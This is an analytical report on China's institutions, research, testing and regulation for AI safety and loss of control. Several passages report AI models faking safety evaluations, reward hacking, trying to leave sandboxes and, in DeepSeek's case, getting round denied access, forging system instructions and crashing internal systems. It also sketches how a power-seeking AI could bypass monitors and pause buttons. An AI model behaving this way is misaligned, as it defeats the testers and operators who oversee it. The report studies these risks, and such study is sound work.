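Security officials differ in whether they mention loss of control. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, listed five challenges to AI *anquan* on 1 September 2026. The second was leaps in model capability that upset established approaches to safety, and Wang said that a risk of extreme loss of control was emerging. Twelve days later the minister of state security published a list of six risks and did not mention loss of control. Wang's list is the better guide to WG9, because the CAC, not the Ministry of State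 Security, guides TC260.

The group's early agenda touches on each of these concerns. WG9 first met on 31 March in Zhuhai, where Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore mutual recognition of test results between countries. In early April TC260 published six priorities for the year: risk grading, measures of how mature a developer's safety work is, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The list does not name loss of control, though work on agents or guardrails could address it. The agenda is also likely to include political control. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found political requirements have increasingly entered Chinese technical standards for generative AI.

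The membership also points to more ordinary business. By April, WG9 had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report for European standards bodies. Companies join such groups mainly because the standards will affect what they can sell. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that the second meeting, in May, drew more than 350 people from over 200 organisations to discuss 16 proposed standards. The state has clearly found people to work on AI *anquan*, but most of them seem to be working on products that exist now, and they remain employees of the organisations that sent them.

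### ByteDance's new department

The clearest recent case of a Chinese organisation assigning people to frontier risk is at a company, TikTok's owner ByteDance. In October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, created a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, using "alignment" in its usual AI safety sense. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that the department's head, Yan Lin, answers directly to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui. The department's remit covers the safety of agents and the danger that advanced models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

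ByteDance staffed the department partly by moving in its existing Responsible AI team and part of the team behind its chat models. Seed also plans to recruit an initial ten researchers, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Their work will include safety training, tools for monitoring and explaining what models do, and test environments for agents. In its recruitment post, quoted in Spanish in IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, Seed promises the team resources in keeping with research on frontier models. The News International reports a stronger promise, of resources comparable to those of the frontier-model teams. Either level of resources would be valuable because computing power is scarce at Chinese laboratories, but outsiders will find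 it hard to check whether the team receives them.

Hiring ten people costs ByteDance little, so the recruitment alone is weak evidence of a research priority. The reporting line is stronger evidence, because a safety chief who answers to the head of research can at least object before a model is finished. Chinese developers have mostly treated this work as part of company-wide compliance, and ByteDance's Seed is reportedly the first frontier laboratory in China with a separate department for it. Seed cites commercial reasons as well as caution, arguing that safety now determines whether a company can deploy its models on a large scale.

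ByteDance also shows why a department's name is a poor guide to its work. In August 2026 the company reportedly formed a separate department for "AI data and safety" under the former TikTok executive Wang Yinglei. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) traces it to a data team from 2023 and describes its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking data for ByteDance's models. A count of safety departments by title would include both this one and Yan's, but only Yan's has a published remit for frontier risk.

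ByteDance's hiring shows how little it takes to make a commitment visible. Within days, outsiders knew who led its department, where the first staff came from, how many more it would hire and what they would do. CnAISDA had existed for over a year and a half by then, but the most detailed published accounts of it name only its leaders and members, and no one who works for it full-time. We can't treat a company's hiring as evidence of what the state wants, although stricter regulators might well have encouraged it.

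### The case for existing institutions

Defenders of the Chinese arrangement can answer that Beijing often works through existing institutions, so it is no surprise that CnAISDA has no payroll. They have good precedents. A group of institutions founded the AI Industry Alliance in October 2017, and CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* uses it as a case study of how such alliances help carry out China's AI strategy. Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee* describes a committee on AI governance that a cybersecurity association set up in October 2023, with 58 member organisations including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab. Making CnAISDA a coalition also spared the government from choosing between the rival groups that wanted to become the national institute.

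The possible staff numbers also support the defenders. If each of CnAISDA's eight founding members employed 13 people full-time on frontier safety, China would have 104, about as many as the British institute had in 2025. A large university or laboratory could easily employ 13 such people, and an outsider who looked only at CnAISDA would count none of them. The lack of central staff is therefore consistent with a substantial national effort, and is only weak evidence that Chinese concern is for show.

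The answer works less well for coordination among those people. The British institute can decide which model to test next and assign its own staff to test it. CnAISDA has no evident power to make CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab test the same model, share their findings or publish a result that embarrasses a developer. Existing institutions could do all this if the government told one of them to take the lead. But Chinese authorities also create specialised bodies when they see a need, as they did with Beijing's city institute and the new working group at TC260. So a habit of relying on existing institutions can't alone explain why no national body has the task of testing frontier models before release.

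If the network simply represented a serious programme in public, we would also expect its members to receive new staff and new instructions. They have begun to receive instructions, in the form of CAICT's wider benchmark and Zhou's working group, but there is much less evidence of new staff. Nick Corvino noted that safety teams there also still have to compete with other work for resources.

CnAISDA fits the diplomatic reading closely. It has famous leaders with foreign contacts, had no staff of its own when researchers looked, and does most of its work with visitors. Its members seem to fit the hedging reading better, because they have specialists inside existing institutes who prepare tests that the state could later make compulsory. The sincere reading explains why Yao, Zeng and others spent years campaigning for an institute, and it may explain much of what their own teams do. It explains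 the government's part less well. Officials supported the campaign once it offered China a place among the foreign institutes, but they had still given CnAISDA no testing role of its own when outside researchers last examined it, in 2025.

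## Papers and tests of models

The specialists at China's existing institutes publish their work, and the number of papers has grown quickly. Between spring and autumn 2023, Concordia AI counted about six Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models. By mid-2026 its database was gaining 50 to 60 a month, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, the notes to a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode by Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China that July. More Chinese scientists clearly work on AI safety than before. Judging whether the state wanted them to requires knowing what the papers are about and who paid for them.

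### How Concordia AI counts papers

For *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), Concordia AI collected papers and preprints (papers that scientists post online before other scientists have reviewed them). It kept those that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and were about large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. It found nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that.

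The staff counted a research group as a main one if any of its members was among the last two or three names on at least three of the papers. Those places usually go to the senior scientists who guided the work. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities. In eight of the 11, at least one of these senior scientists had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or ranked among the top 2 per cent of scientists in the field by citations. Established researchers had therefore taken up the subject by 2024.

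Estimates of the field's growth depend on the starting point. The Cognitive Revolution describes a more than tenfold rise from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. The rise is eight- to tenfold from Concordia AI's own figure of six, and three- to fourfold from spring 2024.

Counting only papers on large models probably exaggerates the growth. A group that studied how to fool image-recognition software in 2022 would not be counted, but it would be if it later studied how to fool chatbots, even if it was no more interested in safety than before. Many AI researchers switched to large models in these years.

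The share of Chinese AI papers that are about safety would be more informative than the number. Suppose, using invented totals, that Chinese researchers published 200 papers a month on large models in 2023 and 2,000 a month in 2026. Six safety papers would be 3 per cent of the 2023 total, and 55 would be 2.75 per cent of the 2026 total. The share would have fallen slightly even though the count had risen ninefold. We don't have the real totals, so we can't say whether safety research has grown faster than other AI research in China.

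The comparison with other countries is also rough. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month, so China's output could be anywhere from equal to theirs to several times smaller.

All these figures for China come from one database, Concordia AI's. ChinaTalk reports that Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten Chinese papers on frontier safety, but that share also comes from Concordia AI. Concordia AI also contributes to the research it counts. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's Brian Tse and a colleague worked on a Peking University-led paper about AI deception. An independent count would be useful for both reasons.

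### Which papers concern loss of control

Concordia AI's definition of frontier safety covers much more than loss of control. In 2024 it included methods for watermarking AI-generated text and detecting deepfakes, as well as FLAMES, a set of tests from Shanghai AI Lab that checks whether models' answers are harmless and consistent with Chinese values such as harmony. The table sorts some examples from Concordia AI's publications and The Cognitive Revolution by how much they would help people stay in control of an AI system.

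| Topic | Chinese example | Bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Content and values | FLAMES | Slight |
| Robustness to attack | *STRONG-VLA* (2026), on protecting models that control robots | Indirect, since an attacker might otherwise redirect the robot |
| Misuse | PACEbench (2025), which tests hacking skills | Indirect, since a runaway system could use the same skills |
| Scalable oversight | Work at Peking University on "weak-to-strong" correction, in which a weaker model corrects a stronger one | Direct |
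| Deception | *DeceptionBench* (2025) | Direct |
| Self-replication | *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024) | Direct |
| Interpretability | *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026) | Direct, if it reveals aims that a model's answers conceal |

Scalable oversight means finding ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Concordia AI described the Chinese work on it in 2024 as preliminary.

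Sorting the papers by title can lead to mistakes. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) is about outsiders who attack robot-control models with manipulated inputs, though its title suggests a study of AI that turns against its users.

We also lack a breakdown of the 2026 papers by topic. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, gives a partial view by featuring a few papers in each issue. In early 2025 it featured papers on superalignment, meaning the alignment of AI more capable than people. Later issues covered deception by AI agents and the risk that agents copy themselves, and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covered agent security and interpretability. Loss of control is therefore a regular subject of Chinese research. We can't tell how common it is, because the editors of a safety newsletter would look for such papers even if they were rare.

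The research follows foreign work closely. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where the speakers' slides credited earlier work by Apollo Research, Palisade Research, the UK AI Security Institute and other foreign groups. The first paragraph of a 2025 paper whose last author is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab cites Guaranteed Safe AI, a Western research agenda.

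Repeating a foreign test on Chinese models resembles the borrowing of wording in some official documents, but it takes more effort. A drafter can add "loss of control" to a list of risks in a minute, whereas a research group needs engineers and computing power to repeat a test. The repeated tests are therefore better evidence of concern, though the concern may be only the researchers'.

### Models that cheat on tests

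*Evaluation Faking*, a Chinese paper from 2025, considers whether AI models behave differently when they recognise a safety test. If they do, tests could understate the danger to users. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2 per cent of requests when it recognises a test and to 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it recognises half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 6 per cent. If it learns to recognise them all, they will measure 2 per cent and may think the model has become safer, although its users still get dangerous answers 10 per cent of the time.

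A related problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Colville gives a well-known example from 2016 in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly without finishing the race. In a June 2026 paper on how to reward coding agents, Alibaba's Qwen team calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal.

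Three months later Alibaba Token Hub, the business group that includes the Qwen team, tested whether agents would try to find answers by leaving a sandbox, a test environment closed off from other computers. The researchers compared Alibaba's latest model, Qwen3.8, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, so the results don't show whether anyone could have stopped the models.

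DeepSeek has disclosed more about its own model. Colville reports that the model reached the code-sharing site GitHub through other channels after being denied access. It also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. Other developers have been less open. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems during training, but did not mention a tendency to leave the sandbox for answers. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 in August 2026 in a sandbox that allowed access to selected websites, the model went straight to GitHub.

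None of the Chinese papers that Colville examined describes a model breaking out of a properly secured sandbox. Even so, DeepSeek chose to publish an embarrassing result, as we would expect from people who take loss of control seriously. The company also had a commercial reason to study the problem, because customers won't pay for a coding agent that fakes its results. The research shows that Chinese developers investigate uncontrolled behaviour when it makes their products worse. We can infer little from it about the state's priorities, since a company needs no grant to study its own model.

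### What the acknowledgements could show

For university research, the grants listed in a paper's acknowledgements are the best evidence of a link to a state priority. A grant number usually identifies the programme, which shows whether officials, a laboratory or the scientist chose the subject.

Acknowledgements are imperfect evidence of research priorities. Scientists often list a grant only loosely related to the paper because funders expect publications. A paper can also list several grants. And a 2023 grant may pay for a 2026 paper, so a recent change in priorities would show up late.

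We lack a count of the grants behind Chinese safety papers, although anyone could make one from a random sample. The known funding calls suggest that the NSFC's special programme supports only a small share of them. Chinese researchers publish 50 to 60 safety papers a month, or 600 to 720 a year. The programme probably paid for about three safety projects. Even if each produced ten papers a year, which would be a lot, they would account for 30 papers, or 4 to 5 per cent of the total. Most of the money must come from elsewhere, such as ordinary grants, laboratory budgets and companies.

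The growth in papers is therefore better evidence of scientists' interest than of a state priority. It is still some evidence of the state's attitude, because Chinese funders and universities have let this research grow, and a government that considered talk of runaway AI a foreign trick to slow China down could have discouraged it.

A paper on loss of control doesn't prove that its author fears a catastrophe. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues talked over lunch about their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The professor said no and asked, "do Americans do that?" Scientists may study deceptive models because the problem is interesting, because leading conferences accept papers on it, or because a foreign group has just published a method they can improve. We can't tell from one conversation which motive is most common,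 but a professor with any of these motives would add to Concordia AI's count.

### Red lines and yellow lines

Besides publishing papers, Chinese institutions test models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. This framework is separate from TC260's Framework and has no official force.

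The two organisations also published test results for seven risks. Four of these directly concern loss of control, a much larger share than in any of the funding guides: uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. The other three are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and persuasion and manipulation.

Each risk has two limits. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a danger the authors consider intolerable. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where developers can use it normally and keep monitoring it. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, its developer should suspend development, deployment or both. In the first tests, every model was in the green or yellow zone.

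Shanghai AI Lab's red lines are more demanding than anything in TC260's Framework because they link a test result to a decision. But the lab can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek stop work on a model that crosses one. The tests are good, but the limits remain a proposal until a regulator or a developer adopts them.

The same team updated the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), which also adds ways to reduce the risks. The team presents the work as an application of the "AI-45° Law", which Zhou introduced in 2024. Under this law, safety should rise as fast as capability, following a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Labenz found Chinese models below the line, and says that people in the field in China hardly dispute this.

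The law is a useful slogan but a poor measurement, because the angle depends on the tests' scales. Suppose a model gains ten points on a capability test and five on a safety test, which puts it below the line. If the safety test were scored out of 200 instead of 100, the same improvement would be ten points and the model would be exactly on the line. The red and yellow lines avoid this problem because they refer to particular dangerous abilities.

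The results of tests like these also go out of date quickly. Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench because they thought existing hacking tests were too easy. Their version hid vulnerable computers among secure ones, required attackers to combine several flaws, and added real defences. In late 2025 they reported that seven leading models could exploit some single flaws, did much worse on larger networks, and never got past the defences. They concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat. By the following summer, agents from OpenAI had escaped a sandbox and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To warn people in time, a laboratory therefore has to repeat its tests on every new generation of models.

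### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI repeatedly tests models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. An early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reports that the highest risk index for any model rose over one year by 17 per cent for chemical risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks and 50 per cent for loss of control.

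These are running maximums, so they can't fall, and one badly protected model is enough to raise them. The average model may have changed much less. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk, while the risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early and then declined in areas such as cyberattacks.

In the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to a Concordia AI report that AI Safety in China announced in May. A possible reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of requests for help with a cyberattack and teach the model to refuse them. Examples of a model secretly working against its instructions are much harder to collect, because a model that does this well won't be caught.

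Companies also have stronger incentives to deal with misuse. A regulator or journalist can ask a chatbot for a dangerous recipe and publish the answer, but few outsiders can tell whether a model would resist shutdown. So the growing number of papers about deception won't necessarily lead to better-behaved models. However, the platform covers both foreign and Chinese models, so the stagnation in the first-quarter report is not evidence of a specifically Chinese failure.

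Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and reported the following month that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase could come from new tests rather than more dangerous models, so the new figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

The platform now compares capability and safety scores for 47 models. Nathan Labenz notes on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, that Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety group, reached a similar ranking by measuring how hard models' safeguards are to bypass. OpenAI and Anthropic did best, followed by Google and xAI, with Chinese developers last. Labenz thinks most of the gap between the United States and China would disappear without OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic sponsored the episode, but Gleave's ranking supports the order.

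Publishing these comparisons is a modest risk for a Beijing group because they show Chinese companies behind American ones, but the authorities don't seem to mind. The *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper have both covered the platform, which suggests that official media consider tests for loss of control a respectable subject.

### What CAICT tests

CAICT's November 2025 report found that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods but emphasise different subjects. According to AI Safety in China, foreign tests concentrate more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values. CAICT runs one of the main Chinese sets of tests itself, so it had little reason to invent this difference.

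An experiment by CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group shows how the emphasis affects research. The testers examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers. ChinAI reports that 6 per cent of this reasoning involved sensitive categories, which the testers called a new type of "content security risk". Researchers who worry about loss of control read the same kind of text for signs that a model plans to deceive its user, but the testers used it to look for unsuitable content.

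CAICT has also studied misuse in detail. In July 2025 it published risk ratings for 15 coding models, of which nine were from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. When testers asked models to rewrite code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7 per cent of the time.

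These figures are embarrassing for Chinese developers, and a body that wanted only to advertise Chinese AI would have left them out. But ChinAI points out that CAICT anonymized most of the results. Customers can't tell which models were dangerous, so the developers had less reason to fix them.

So far, most of CAICT's results are about current problems such as bad code and hallucinations, which again fits the hedging reading. Its hallucination tests covered 15 models, and ChinAI reports that every one had a rate above 10 per cent. The emphasis may change with CAICT's wider 2026 benchmark, and published results on named models would be the clearest sign that the new tests matter.

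### What Chinese developers publish

Most of the 17 companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024 have not shown publicly that they are doing everything they promised. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second update that year, counted at least 12 companies worldwide with frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out the tests and precautions a developer will use as its models become more capable. The number had more than doubled during 2025.

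DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a frontier-risk framework by December, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The article reports on an index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. All the Chinese companies got a D, and no company in the index did better than a C. The reviewers credited Chinese companies with labelling AI content and reporting incidents, both of which Chinese law requires. Z.ai said it was working on a plan for existential risk.

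In the July 2026 edition, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the American company xAI and the French company Mistral also did not answer. Plans for controlling very advanced AI were the weakest category across the industry.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by the day of release.

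The 3.6 per cent figure probably makes the developers look worse than they are. The count goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few people tested language models for dangerous abilities. It also gives a minor release the same weight as a company's best model, and the report has no comparable figure for American developers. It is harder to dismiss the narrower finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

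Companies may test privately and show the results to regulators. The Cognitive Revolution reports that some are in contact with the CAC every week or even every day. Labenz's best guess is that the Seoul commitments went unmet because Chinese companies consider standards the government's job and think publishing their own would be overstepping. That could explain the missing frameworks, but it explains the missing test results less well, because a company can report how its model behaved without setting a standard for anyone else.

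People at some of the same companies have also contributed to advice that goes further than the companies' practice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, it recommends tests for dangerous abilities before release, with thresholds set in advance. The report doesn't represent the positions of the contributors' employers, but it shows that people at these companies know what such tests would involve.

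### Staged releases

A developer can also limit the danger by releasing a model in stages, giving access to a small group first and looking for problems before letting in more users. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and in October it reported that Kimi had introduced curbs on cyberattacks. Both steps require a greater sacrifice than a pledge, because a developer that delays or restricts a model gives its competitors an opportunity.

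Staging matters more in China than in most places because many Chinese models have open weights. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models this way. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't correct or recall it. Labenz found that Chinese officials and researchers seem comfortable with this, partly because they believe the state could remove a dangerous model from the Chinese internet. Other governments couldn't do the same, and a copy abroad could still harm people in China.

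The models' built-in safeguards are often weak. According to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, the China Media Project needed about five minutes in autumn 2025 to get instructions for making anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the safeguards on some other models took up to seven hours to break.

Z.ai's experience also suggests that companies don't fully control what they disclose. It published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said they were all already public. Colville reports that the list later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says future findings will come out through state databases. That practice makes sense for software flaws, which attackers could exploit. But if it spread to reports of models escaping their sandboxes, outsiders would lose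 one of their few sources of information on loss of control in China.

In late September, Alibaba's researchers published their finding that GLM-5.3 had tried to leave its sandbox. Z.ai had already begun the model's staged release, so the paper can't have been the reason for it. The staged release would be stronger evidence of concern about loss of control if Z.ai had delayed the model because of that behavior.

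## From framework language to rules and standards

No Chinese rule required Z.ai to test GLM-5.3 for loss of control before releasing it. Under the hedging interpretation, officials name the risk now so that they can require such tests when it becomes more immediate. AI agents have posed a mild form of this risk in ordinary offices since early 2026, so we can begin to check whether the framework language leads to rules.

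### What companies already had to do

Since August 2023, Chinese regulators have required companies to register any generative model that can influence opinion, and to pass a security assessment, before releasing it to the public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer must show, including that the model upholds socialist values and does not discriminate.

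TC260 once came close to including frontier risks in this check. In a February 2024 draft of the standard for the tests, it told developers to watch for long-term risks, such as models that copy themselves, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The version it issued in April 2025 covers 31 risks, from harmful content to unreliable service, but does not require tests for these abilities. Zhang and colleagues see the draft as a precedent for adding such tests. I think the draft also counts slightly against the hedging reading, because the wording came first and no test followed.

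The check also misses research and internal use, where loss of control would probably appear first. According to an article in the journal *Science*, summarised by AI Safety in China, Chinese regulation concentrates on companies that provide AI services and exempts scientific research and the open release of models. A rule about public services would not cover an incident like the one in which DeepSeek's model brought down some of the company's internal systems.

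An April 2026 regulation on ethics reviews does apply to work inside laboratories. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they start, and experts must also review some high-risk projects. A committee could ask how the researchers would stop an agent that misbehaved. Whether committees will ask this depends partly on supporting standards. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write them, according to AI Safety in China.

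### The steps since September 2025

| Date | Document | Whom it binds | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies | Nobody; guidance for companies that provide generative AI | Not mentioned |
| October 2025 | AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | The state, in general terms; no new duties for developers | Not mentioned |
| April 2026 | TC260's priorities for the year | Nobody outside the committee | Not mentioned |
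| Spring 2026 | TC260's report on agent safety | Nobody | Implied by measures that let people intervene |
| May 2026 | Agent policy from three agencies | Mainly officials, who are to carry it out | Named as an operational risk |
| Due about December 2027 | Mandatory standard for agents | Anyone who offers an agent it covers | Unknown until a text appears |

The emergency guidelines were a response to a demand from China's leaders. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later Xi told the Politburo that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. They may be right, but the inclusion of AI security incidents in the plan doesn't show which catastrophes officials have in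 mind.

TC260's examples are more familiar dangers. The most severe of its four levels includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, and the next includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Companies are to grade an incident by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. A model that copied itself inside a laboratory might have caused no loss or harm yet, so a company could easily grade the incident low. AI Safety in China found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines and none to loss of control. Still, a company that follows the guidelines will have a response team, regular drills and a plan for suspending its service, which would help in a worse emergency.

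A month later China revised the Cybersecurity Law and added Article 20, on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethics guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight. A national law outranks every other document in the table, but this article belongs to a chapter on support and promotion and creates no new obligations for developers. Its wording is so broad that a ministry could cite it to justify a programme on deceptive models or, just as easily, a data centre.

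Besides its six priorities for 2026, TC260 has a longer plan, drafted in January 2025, that lists the standards needed to put the first Framework into practice. According to Concordia AI, TC260 had not updated that plan by April 2026 to reflect version 2.0, which made preventing loss of control a principle. An updated plan would be the natural place to announce a standard on preventing loss of control.

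The committee's 90-page report on agents, published that spring, is more detailed. It lists 11 threats to an agent's perception, planning, memory and actions. Most are practical, such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to the next. It proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years, starting with a general security framework. It also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. AI Safety in China takes this as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. That is plausible, although a bank would want the same limits on any software that could move its money.

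### What "operational loss of control" means

The spread of the agent OpenClaw made the subject urgent. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned about it on 5 February 2026, and in March central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies because they were worried about data. On 8 May the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued their joint policy on agents.

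According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. An official quoted in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) grouped "behavioral loss-of-control" (行为失控) with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. The other items on both lists suggest that the agencies mean an agent that does something its user did not want or permit.

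The policy's wording is weaker than the Reuters account of it. Reuters reported that developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. In the translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, these four verbs appear in a paragraph on better tools for building and running agents. The agencies want such tools to exist, but this wording doesn't oblige any particular company to use them.

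The four verbs do describe a sensible procedure, and engineers already know how to carry it out. Suppose an office agent misunderstands an instruction and starts to delete emails, as China's cybersecurity emergency team warned OpenClaw might. Monitoring software detects an unusual run of deletions. The operator intervenes by pausing the agent, blocks further damage by withdrawing its permission to delete, and recovers the emails from a backup.

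The Framework's scenario of a power-seeking AI is much harder to handle because the system may work against each step. It could bypass the monitor and the pause button, as well as the Framework's circuit breakers, and if it has copied itself to a computer elsewhere, restoring a backup will not remove that copy.

Whether a monitor is good enough depends heavily on whether the company can recover from the actions it misses. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent attempts ten forbidden actions a day and its monitor stops 99 per cent of them. On average, one gets through every ten days. A company can tolerate that if the action is deleting an email, but not if it is sending a copy of the model to a computer that nobody supervises, because one success is enough to put a copy outside the company's control.

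According to the Reuters report, the agencies also say users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous actions. This safeguard also works best against honest mistakes, because a user can veto a step only if the agent reports it truthfully.

### The mandatory standard

The agencies' policy supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security. Seven weeks later the state opened a project with a broader title, "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". It is the first of 29 projects listed in the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), dated 27 June. China's Standardization Law bars anyone from selling or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, so this one would bind companies.

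The drafters are the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the cybersecurity emergency team, working under TC260. They have 18 months, until late December 2027. That is longer than for any other standard in the notice, which mostly covers machinery such as hedge trimmers and woodworking saws. It is unclear how far they have got since June.

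The CAC official who explained the May policy cited a State Council target for 2027 of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents and similar applications. If the government meets that target and the mandatory standard stays on its current timetable, most of the intended users will have agents before the standard is ready.

Regulators can move faster than this. The CAC and four other agencies issued final rules on AI companions in April 2026, four months after the first draft, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They ban virtual partners for minors. The draft would also have required companies to have a person take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user talks of suicide. The final rules replace this requirement for human control with one for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China says the change makes compliance easier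 for industry.

We can guess at the agent standard's contents from the voluntary guidance around it. On 1 July TC260 released advice on how to assess, deploy, operate and retire agents securely, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Four weeks later it asked for comments on a draft about how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. The draft covers identity checks, access control and secure communication, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026). In *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, Ma (2026) describes a separate set of eight guidance documents, which includes identity codes for agents. These codes could help investigators find out whose agent caused an accident, but they would be less useful against an agent that stole another agent's identity.

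### Do the rules create work for researchers?

A regulator can create demand for research by requiring something that nobody can yet do. Governments have done this with cars by setting emission limits that manufacturers could not meet when the law passed. A Chinese rule requiring proof that an agent would never resist shutdown would have a similar effect, because nobody has a reliable way to prove it.

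None of the documents in the table contains such a requirement. The May policy comes closest, with its call for tools that detect abnormal behaviour. Detecting a model that conceals its aims is an open research problem, but a company can meet the policy's call with software that flags mass deletions. The policy will probably lead to much more engineering work than research on why models resist correction.

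The mandatory standard is also limited by what laboratories can test. If its drafters required a test that no laboratory could perform, no company could lawfully sell an agent and the adoption target would be out of reach, so they are more likely to choose existing tests. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which China Mobile staff published in July 2026, contains one set of candidates. It has 55 measures in four areas, and its methods include attack-and-defence exercises. It is a draft for an international internet standards body and has no force in China, but China Mobile is the first-named drafter of the mandatory standard.

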